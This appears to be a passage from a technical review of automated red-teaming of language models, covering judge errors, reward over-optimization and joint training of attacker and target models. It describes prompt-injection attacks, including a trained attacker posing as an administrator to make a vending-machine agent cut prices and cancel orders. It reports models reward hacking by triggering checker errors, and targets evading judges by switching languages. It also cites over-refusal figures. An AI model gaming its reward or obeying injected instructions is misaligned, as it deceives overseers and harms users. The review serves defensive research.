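Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that score answers during training, mostly in mathematics and code. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is really correct. In red-teaming terms, suppose a judge flags a share a of harmless replies at random and misses a share b of real failures. A harmless reply then earns a on average, and a real failure earns 1 − b. The difference between them is

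1 − a − b.

Subtracting the group average removes the reward that both kinds of reply get by chance, so training depends on this difference. When a is 0.02 and b is 0.10, the difference is 0.88, and the generator still learns in the right direction, though slightly more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions. The trained model still scored 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% with correct verdicts, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

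An error is exploitable if the generator can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. In another experiment in the review, Egashira and colleagues altered a correct checker for arithmetic problems so that it also accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with one such word solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under the unaltered checker. With another word, its progress stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third error, which occurred only half the time its trigger was present. If the model rarely wrote the word before training, the checker may have looked almost perfect, so a low initial error rate is weak protection against exploitation.

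A tester can distinguish the two kinds of error by comparing how often the judge flags harmless replies before and after training. If the judge flags 2% of the harmless replies to the starting generator's tests and 30% of those to the trained generator's tests, training has moved the generator towards tests that trigger the judge's errors. If the errors were purely random, the two rates would be about the same. The comparison requires someone or something other than the judge to identify which replies are harmless.

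### Three judges for false statements

The judge's training data can determine whether a generator finds failures in the target model or only errors in the judge. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained three judges for the same task, making a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 write false statements. The generator was GPT-2 Large, trained with PPO. Its reward combined the judge's confidence that GPT-3's text was false with a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. Without the bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

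The team trained the first judge, an ensemble of five classifiers, on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labeled true or false. The trained generator's prompts produced completions that this judge classified as false 95% of the time, but the completions showed no tendency to be untrue. Most were insults or descriptions of violence that made no checkable claim. The judge had only two labels, and it labeled this text "false".

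For the second judge, the team sampled statements from GPT-3, the target model, clustered them by their embeddings and drew evenly from the clusters to get a varied set. Many statements were opinions, or were too vague or obscure to call true or false, so the team added a third label, "neither", and paid people to label 20,000 statements by common knowledge. Each statement got two labels, which matched 60.5% of the time. The combined labels were 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The generator trained against this judge wrote mainly about American politics, and the completions touched on subjects that often attract misinformation.

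The third judge learned from the same 20,000 statements, but with ChatGPT's labels, which matched the human labels 54% of the time. The generator exploited this judge too. The table shows each judge's accuracy on statements held out from its training data, and the share of GPT-3's text it classified as false before and after the generator was trained.

| Source of labels | Accuracy on true / false / neither | Called false before | Called false after | Typical completions |
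|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK | 78% / 75% / no such label | 61% | 95% | Insults and violence |
| People | 90% / 44% / 19% | 30% | 74% | Political statements |
| ChatGPT | 87% / 63% / 58% | 17% | 76% | Insults and code-like nonsense |

Anyone choosing by validation accuracy would have picked the wrong judge. The human-labeled judge averaged 51% across its three labels, the ChatGPT-labeled one 69% and the CREAK one 77%. Guessing gives 33% with three labels and 50% with two, but after adjusting for chance, the two exploited judges still scored about twice as high as the human-labeled one. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each judge was tested on its own kind of labels. Still, they are consistent with a general problem with validation data, which resembles the judge's training data when a generator's outputs may not. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*,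 a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also reports that many learned judges generalize poorly to unfamiliar material and that their measured accuracy may not match their usefulness in training.

The evidence that the human-labeled judge did better is thin. Nobody labeled the new completions, so the 74% is the judge's own score, and the only other evidence comes from reading samples. Several of the ten samples in the paper break off or turn into gibberish. Political statements were rare in the judge's training data. Of the statements people had labeled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Democrats. Casper and colleagues take the political completions as a sign that the judge had generalized to a new subject, but the generator may instead have found a subject on which the judge was unreliable.

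There is better evidence that the other two judges failed, because the completions that fooled them were not classified as false by the judge trained on human labels. In a separate experiment on toxic text from a smaller model, the team did check the result with a second classifier, which classified 31% of the completions as toxic, up from less than 1% without the generator's prompts. That classifier had also supplied the labels for training the judge, so the two could share errors.

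### False successes in a bank's test system

All four kinds of false success can occur in one system. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, researchers at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia train a generator against the filters around a financial-services application. When they checked early results by hand, they found that the reward could overstate the number of confirmed breaks. Some apparent successes came from the testing system itself, and others were failures of a different kind from the one they were looking for.

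When a fault occurs, the system treats missing evidence as a failed attack. If the target returns an empty reply, or the program can't read the judge's verdict, the test gets the lowest possible reward and is then removed from the training batch. Removing it matters because the generator also learns from rewards of zero. Suppose three tests in a group of four earn 0.3, and the fourth hits a server fault and gets 0. The plain GRPO formula would give the three an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so the generator would learn to avoid the wording that happened to coincide with the fault.

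Another check confirms that the test contains what the target is supposed to find. One target is a detector of personal information, such as names and phone numbers. The generator receives a particular value, for example a made-up phone number, and has to write a text in which the detector misses it. The generator may disguise the number but can't omit it or change a digit, because then the detector wouldn't have missed the prescribed value. The reward therefore includes a direct search for that value, and a test without it earns nothing for evading the detector.

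A direct search for a number can reject valid tests, since a number written in unusual characters may still be readable. The researchers compared three more flexible checkers on stored examples. One used a model to transcribe the text from an image of the test, then a program to match it. The other two were Claude Opus 4.8 and TypeSafe Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of prose. The table gives their errors on 800 queries about texts the generator had written.

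| Checker | Said the value was missing when it was present | Said the value was present when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| TypeSafe Jev | 3.0% | 2.5% |

Errors in the first column deny the generator a reward for a valid test, and errors in the second reward it for an invalid one. Transcription and matching would therefore discard almost a fifth of the valid tests, and many of those are probably the best disguised.

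The researchers also examined whether the judge had credited the right failure. Their scorers for specific policies already had a rule against crediting unrelated failures, but a language model applies this rule and can get it wrong. They searched the records for successes where Opus 4.8's explanation suggested that the target had done something other than what the goal required, and found 274. One of the researchers read the goal, the success criterion and the reply in each case, and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Jev, used as a second judge, rejected 223 of them, or 81.4%.

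That result needs a baseline, because Jev is generally stricter than Opus. On the wider set of recorded replies, Jev rejected 33.5% of the breaks that Opus had credited. It rejected the known errors much more often, which suggests that it can recognize many of them. But some of the other breaks it rejected may have been real, and a generator trained with Jev as its judge would get no reward for those. The researchers also trained a small model, Laya, to copy Opus's verdicts, and it agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time. They did not test it on the 274 cases. Laya may well have learned Opus's mistakes too, so its high agreement is no evidence that it would reject them.

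The study used only one reviewer, so it did not measure how often a second would have disagreed. The 274 cases came from a search for suspicious explanations, so they don't show how common such errors are or whether the generator had learned to seek them. The comparison used only stored replies, and the researchers did not train a generator with the repaired reward. A generator trained against Jev would be rewarded for finding Jev's own errors.

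### Which errors a generator finds

A judge may have dozens of weak spots that a generator never discovers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies which ones it does discover, though using mathematics questions, not red-teaming. The model in training answers a question, and a language-model judge compares its answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer, such as a single punctuation mark, a bare claim that the answer is right, or an opening phrase with no reasoning after it.

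Training can reinforce one of these patterns only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as

N · p · a,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers that show the pattern before training, and a is the share of such answers the judge accepts. With their 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the model writes only 0.3% of the time earns less than one.

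The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which by itself wrote such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. To test the idea, they first fine-tuned it to write 14 patterns at different rates, which they varied between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the judge accepted it. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges and no KL penalty.

In all 12 runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which combines how often the model writes a pattern with how readily the judge accepts it. The pattern the judge accepted most readily came first in 6 of these runs, and the pattern the model wrote most often came first in 2. Acceptance rate alone still predicted well whether a pattern would be exploited at all, and including frequency helped most in predicting which pattern would come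 first. The team also fine-tuned the model on only two patterns in six further runs, chosen so that exposure favored one and either frequency or acceptance alone favored the other, and exposure predicted the result correctly in all six.

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard questions, which the untrained model solved only once or twice in eight attempts. When correct answers are rare, an accepted exploit may be the only success in its GRPO group, which gives it a large advantage. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard questions and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones. A rewarded answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard questions and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. If red-teaming works the same way, false positives are most dangerous against robust targets, because real successes are rarest there.

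Fixing one weak spot protected the judge only briefly. In two runs, the team blocked the first pattern the model had exploited, and the model exploited another only 10 and 20 training steps later than before. Without blocking, a second pattern sometimes replaced the first if the judge accepted it more often. A more accurate judge was not always safer. Of two related judges, the one with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard questions, while the one with 0.933 was exploited in only one of three. Like Casper and colleagues' result, this suggests that a tester should measure a judge on the odd text a generator might produce as well as on typical answers.

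Red-teaming adds a step between the generator and the judge, because the generator has to write a test that draws a particular kind of harmless reply, which the judge then has to misread. The vague requests for a script that satisfied garak's malware detector are an example. Before training, a tester could estimate how often such errors arise by sending a few thousand of the starting generator's tests to the target and sorting the harmless replies that the judge flags. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples for their estimates, about 5% of the answers in a training run. However, their experiments cover one small model and patterns they already knew about, and a stronger generator may find kinds of error that nobody has looked for.

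### When more reward means worse results

The false successes described so far appear one at a time, but their combined effect over training follows a regular curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this curve for models trained to give answers that people prefer. Having people grade every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large reward model's score as well. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and later fell, a pattern called over-optimization.

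Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. The large reward model's score closely followed

d(α − β d)

for best-of-n selection, and

d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. The constant α measures how fast the real score improves at first, and β how strongly errors in the reward model counteract this later. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n selection. The real score then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000, where d is about 3.2, gives only two thirds of the peak score, although the small reward model rates that answer higher.

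Chance errors alone can't explain the fall in true quality. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves, selecting high scores also selects lucky errors, so true quality still rises, but by less than the score. With equal variances, it rises half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the model keeps scoring them higher after the extra length has stopped helping. The insults that passed for false statements in Casper and colleagues' experiment may have earned high scores for a similar reason.

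Larger reward models reduced β, and more training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Optimizing a larger language model did not noticeably worsen over-optimization. However, Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose and that the curves may not hold for stronger ones. This warning is especially relevant to red-teaming because training makes the generator better at misleading another model.

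*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse. So a flaw in one judge or a preference for long answers doesn't fully explain the curve.

### What KL penalties and early stopping can do

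A KL penalty limits d, so it can keep training away from the falling part of the curve, but it had no other benefit in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, the real score was about the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

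Neither method corrects the judge, and both can keep the generator from reaching weaknesses far from its starting point. Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop, which the training reward doesn't show. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end of training. Every 25 steps, three stronger judges from different companies rechecked the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. The table shows how often all three marked the criterion as not met.

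| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, wrongly marked a criterion as met in only about 10% of its verdicts on medical answers. By the end of training, most of the criteria it newly credited were not actually met. The first rate covers all verdicts and the second only new credits, so they are not directly comparable, but the new credits are the ones the model had just learned to earn. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

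Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no other judge. They have the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers when the criteria are removed. The higher the probability, the more the model has absorbed the criteria. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' score. A tester could try this on a generator, but it might not work because a generator's rubric usually describes the target's reply, not the generator's own text.

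Replacing the judge can also keep training useful for longer. If a team divides a training run into k stages and trains a new reward model on new labels at each stage, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the real score rises by β d log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that the stages' distances sum to d. The gain also depends on getting the new labels from a trustworthy source, because labeling the new answers with the old judge would preserve its errors.

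### Why several judges can share one error

Averaging several judges' scores is another common defense. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models gave better results than single ones, and that groups whose members were pretrained separately did better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But the trained model still exploited errors that all the members shared. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit with language models as judges. Using several judges made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

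The arithmetic of averaging explains why. Suppose each of m judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out, the error in the average score has variance

σ² (1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m).

Averaging the scores of five uncorrelated judges reduces the variance to 20% of a single judge's. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 50%. Real judges can be this similar. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

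Search then uses up part of the gain. If a tester picks the highest-scoring of K tests, Afrin and Shihab show that the average score overstates the chosen test's quality by no more than about

√(2v log K),

where v is the variance of the average error, provided that the errors have no heavy tails and the judges have no constant bias. With a correlation of 0.5, the bound for five judges and 10,000 tests is the same as for one judge and about 250 tests. Averaging therefore allows a longer search, but it doesn't make an unlimited one safe.

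Testers can't detect an error that all the judges share by checking whether the judges agree. If five judges all score a reply 0.9, the reply may be a clear failure, or it may be harmless in a way that misleads all five. Disagreement can help the tester find errors specific to one judge, but finding shared errors requires outside evidence.

### What a held-out judge can detect

A held-out judge plays no part in the reward, so the generator can't train against it directly. Some current work doesn't use one for its main result. *TRAP* (2026), an automated system for getting target models to answer harmful requests, uses a single fixed judge for both the main part of the reward and the reported success rate, and uses other judges only in a separate comparison. A held-out judge would expose the training judge's errors that it doesn't share, as the stronger judges did in Mahmoud and colleagues'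 runs.

A held-out judge detects exploitation but doesn't prevent it, because it doesn't change the generator's reward. If the tester then uses the held-out judge to choose among many saved versions of the generator, the chosen version will tend to be one that this judge overrates. The final measurement therefore needs another judge, or at least tests that played no part in the choice.

A held-out judge may also share the training judge's blind spots. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but that the two made nearly the same kinds of error. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. A better judge from another company may therefore make the same mistakes less often, and a generator that concentrates on triggering those mistakes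 could fool both judges.

A second judge cannot correct for what a shared rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric. When the same kind of judge compared the answers without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. In red-teaming, if the rubric's only criterion were whether a reply mentions a dish with nuts, every judge would count a warning against that dish as a success.

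Afrin and Shihab recommend checking judges against two sources of evidence whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact program and a held-out model. With only one outside source, an error in that source looks the same as an error shared by all the judges, but a second independent source makes it possible to tell them apart. For the recipe assistant, one source could be a database that lists each dish's ingredients, and the other a language model that checks whether the assistant recommended the dish.

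## Training the attacker and the target together

In most of the experiments so far, the target stayed fixed while the generator trained against it. This limits what the generator can learn. If the recipe assistant always fails on Greek desserts, the generator can ask for them until training ends and still earn full reward. In joint training, the target learns too. The assistant gets better at Greek desserts, those requests stop earning reward, and the generator has to find another weakness, such as birthday cakes.

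*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares training an attacker against a fixed target with training both together. In its system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both roles. As the attacker it rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, and as the target it answers the result. When the target was fixed, 86.3% of attacks used a single tactic out of 35 known ones. With joint training, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The share of rewrites that kept the intent of the original request also fell to about 60% against the fixed target, so some of that attacker's successes were probably invalid tests.

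Training only the target has a similar drawback, because it may learn to resist just the attacks in its training set. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the requests before training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after joint training. On DAN, another public collection, the two kinds of training did about equally well (10.4% and 10.6%).

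### Why the two rewards are not exact opposites

The simplest way to reward both sides is to give the target the negative of the attacker's reward, which makes the game zero-sum. Suppose the judge scores each reply from −1 to 1, harmful replies score below 0, and a plain refusal scores 0. Liu and colleagues prove that every reply then scores at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior. The target can always get 0 by refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some test drew a reply that scored below 0, the attacker could do better by sending only that test, so this would not be an equilibrium.

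This guarantee covers only what the judge counts as harmful, and real training may never reach an equilibrium. A target that refuses everything also satisfies the guarantee, so half of the requests that Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites are harmless. The attacker tries to make these look harmful, and the target loses if it refuses them.

For an agent, the usual solution is to reward the target for finishing the user's task. A simple version for the recipe assistant might look like this:

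| What the assistant does | Attacker's reward | Target's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests a dish with nuts | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests a suitable dish without nuts | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses to suggest anything | 0 | 0 |
| Replies with gibberish | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, neither side gets a reward. If the rewards were exact opposites, the attacker would win both. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that opposite rewards would make the attacker's task too easy, because it could win by confusing the target into writing gibberish. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker has to get the target to answer a harmful request helpfully or deflect a harmless one. If a rewritten request no longer matches the original, the attacker loses that comparison and the target learns nothing from it.

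Rewarding helpful answers doesn't always prevent excessive refusal. After training with AdvGame, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.9% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 98.8%.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is the largest published example of joint training. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe each round of training as follows:

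1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one target from a population of models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, such as one tool response, and gives the attacker a goal and some information about the task, such as the user's latest message.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the target and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. The program checks whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
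5. It inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the target continues from there.
6. It scores the attacker on whether the attack achieved its goal, and the target on whether it completed the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The third step gives the attacker much more information than a single score. After each trial, it can see what the target did, often along with token probabilities and comments from judge models. In a separate test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over a series of trials worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

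The validity check enforces the threat model. The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, and sometimes must keep to a set format or length. The check uses both programs and language models.

The attacker and the target also share the scoring. In direct prompt injections, the attacker writes a message that tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as a rule never to reveal a PIN. For most of these rules, a program checks whether the target complied. The attacker's reward is often the exact opposite of the target's. When the attacker tries to get forbidden content, a language model uses a rubric to rate how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. One filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to reword or translate it. Another rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

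OpenAI adapted most of the tasks from ones it already used to train its models, including web browsing, email, function calls and coding. Some attacks are images.

The targets included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. In preliminary runs with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the team trained an attacker against nine frozen models, the attacks it found for one model often failed on others, which suggests it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

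Several experiments tested whether joint training was necessary, using direct injections against a smaller GPT-5 model. Targets trained against a learning attacker became robust faster than those trained against a frozen attacker, and ended up more robust on held-out tests. This was true even when the frozen attacker could try out its drafts. Attackers trained alone did well against their own target but worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse. These results support the design, but the experiments were far smaller than the final run.

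### What GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 achieved

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's July 2026 post announcing GPT-Red, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Some of this advantage comes from testing drafts. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it submitted one untested attack, and did much better when it could practice on the target. In another test, on ten data-theft scenarios, GPT-5.5 kept pace with GPT-Red on the easier ones but then stalled, while GPT-Red kept improving.

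GPT-Red also compromised a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red did this by posing as a trusted administrator. This is good evidence that its attacks can work outside its training environment, although the simulation closely matched the real system.

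After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. To test whether the training generalized, the team trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some datasets and all coding tasks out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between half and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. It also resisted every attack in a collection written by people, since the one attack recorded as successful was a grading error. General capabilities did not decline, and OpenAI's tests for excessive refusal found no sign that the model had become robust by refusing more.

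The 0.05% figure doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol would resist an attacker trained against it. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The generator that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained in stages often broke two other versions of GPT-5.6. That generator used indirect injections and had ten attempts per case, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a model can fail very rarely against one attacker and still fail often against another.

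OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn attacks and requests for forbidden content. People may also find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### Which parts of joint training matter

The smaller published systems use open models, which makes it easier to test one design choice at a time. Paulus and colleagues changed several parts of AdvGame in turn. Unlike Self-RedTeam, AdvGame uses separate models for attacker and target, because they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe. Its judge also compares two replies instead of scoring each one. To keep training stable, AdvGame generates its training examples with an average of each model's recent versions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful reply on three public test sets, as judged by GPT-4o.

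| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and single scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame, full version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Full version, fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Full version, replies scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Full version, no averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

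Training the attacker halved the failure rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The type of judge and the averaging both mattered more. The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest to Self-RedTeam, differing mainly in its separate attacker and in rewards that aren't exact opposites. It did clearly better than Self-RedTeam only on WildJailbreak, so those two changes explain only part of AdvGame's advantage.

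The strength of the attacker matters too. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that if both models start untrained, the target dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first, then alternate between the two models every ten steps. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the target's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the target answered also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, so some of the gain may come from refusing more.

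### Repairing the reward model as well

Joint training improves the target only to the extent that its reward is accurate. If the reward model gives a high score to a harmful reply, training makes that reply more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where both the target and its reward model fail.

ARES doesn't train its attacker. A language model writes each test by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic from fixed lists, and also writes a harmful and a safe reply to it. A judge rates the target's own reply from 0 for safe to 5 for very harmful. Separately, the reward model scores the two prepared replies. Liang and colleagues sort the failures by which component went wrong:

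| Target's reply | Reward model | Used to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores harmful text too high | Reward model |
| Harmful | Scores it low, as it should | Target |
| Harmful | Scores it high | Both |

When an attack succeeds, ARES multiplies the weight w of each element in it by

1 + 0.2 (s/5) + 0.2 min(m/40, 1),

where s is the judge's rating and m is the reward model's score. An attack that draws the most harmful rating and a reward of at least 40 raises the weights by 40%, up to a cap of 0.15. The search therefore moves towards attacks that fool both components. Related elements also become more likely, which keeps the search from concentrating on a few combinations.

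The reward model has to be repaired first, because it supplies the reward for repairing the target. Liang and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B as the target and a 4-billion-parameter reward model. After one round of repair, the share of tests that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. On HarmBench, the share of safe replies rose from 75% to 95%, but wrongful refusals on a separate test rose from 7% to 10%.

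Repairing the reward model seems to account for part of the gain. Repairing only the target, with 3,000 successful attacks, gave it a HarmBench score of 86%, while repairing both gave it 91% with only 2,000 examples. But the 4.3% comes from a second round with the same method, which covers only single messages built from these lists. GPT-Red's attacker can invent new tactics, whereas ARES can look for errors in the reward model that GPT-Red's loop isn't designed to find.

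A different approach, in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), trains the judge alongside the attacker and the target, using labels from a majority vote among several experts.

### Narrowing, forgetting and judge errors

Joint training doesn't reliably keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a few ways of framing its requests, and two methods for keeping token probabilities spread out did not solve this. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), three jointly trained attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, measured by the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal. The attackers' first-attempt success rate against the untrained target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

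A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a learning target with a frozen one. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against the learning target and 50% against the frozen one. Each setup was run only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but joint training appears to delay the loss of variety without preventing it. The attacker was rewarded only for success, and even against a frozen target, attacks that resembled earlier successes worked more often than others. Liu and colleagues found lasting variety, but their attacker reasoned privately before writing, and without that step its attacks were the least varied of all.

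Joint training can also make an attacker worse against models it has not trained against. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, tested the attacker from MAGIC, an earlier joint-training system, on four such models. It succeeded 43.88% of the time after 150 steps but only 14.33% after 300, compared with 33.46% for the untrained attacker. Yu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to a few rewarding attacks. However, the attacker also did worse than the untrained one against MAGIC's own target, succeeding 3.83% of the time compared with 10.50%. It seems to have lost skill in general, perhaps because the target had become too strong for it to learn from.

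The evidence for cycling is weaker. In theory, the recipe assistant could learn to resist dessert requests, forget this while learning about snacks, and then face dessert requests again. Both sides would keep changing without the assistant becoming safer overall. DACE measures this forgetting by replaying old successful attacks and calculating how much their average success rate has risen since they were first used.

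To prevent it, DACE mixes old attacks into each round of the target's training. For each stored attack it counts successes s and failures f, and estimates the threat as

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

A new attack starts with one success, so its estimated success rate is 2/3. Before each round, its counts of successes and failures both shrink by 10%, so old evidence matters less. If the target resists the attack in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49, and if it resists again, to 0.38. DACE deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2, so one lucky refusal isn't enough to remove it.

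With this system, no earlier attacker succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a later target. This result doesn't show how much the target would have forgotten without the stored attacks. In OpenAI's experiments, later attackers were nearly always better than earlier ones against every saved version of the target. This is also evidence against cycling on the attacker's side. Cycling remains a plausible risk, but it did not appear in these measurements.

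Judge errors can reward either model in joint training. The attacker gains when the judge flags an acceptable reply, and the target gains when the judge misses a harmful one. OpenAI observed the first problem in a task whose instructions banned emojis and symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the rule counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases. A target trained on this example would learn to avoid Chinese, which the instructions never prohibited. The tests of GPT-5.6 include a set of similar attacks, so some of the model's improvement on that set may reflect adaptation to the grader.

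AdvGame also provides indirect evidence. When the judge scored each reply separately, both models appeared to earn higher rewards, but GPT-4o rated the target less safe. Paulus and colleagues suspect reward hacking. But the two reward curves came from different kinds of judge, so only the safety results are directly comparable.

It is less clear whether targets learn to hide failures from the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the target no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, because the target could otherwise evade the judge by switching languages. Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training Qwen2.5-7B with one safety classifier and testing it with another. Harmful replies to disguised requests still fell from 30.3% to 15.6%, so the target had not simply learned to fool its training judge. The check can't rule out errors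 that both classifiers share. A target that exploited those errors would appear to become safer during training.

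## Checking the judge against human labels

Comparing two classifiers can't reveal an error they share, so testers also compare a judge's verdicts with labels from people. Even when a judge does well in this comparison, most of the successes it flags can be false. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 tests and the target really fails on 10. The judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. It flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 20 of the 990 harmless answers, or about 29 in all. Its precision is 31%, and it reports an ASR of 2.9% when the true rate is 1%.

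### Correcting a reported rate

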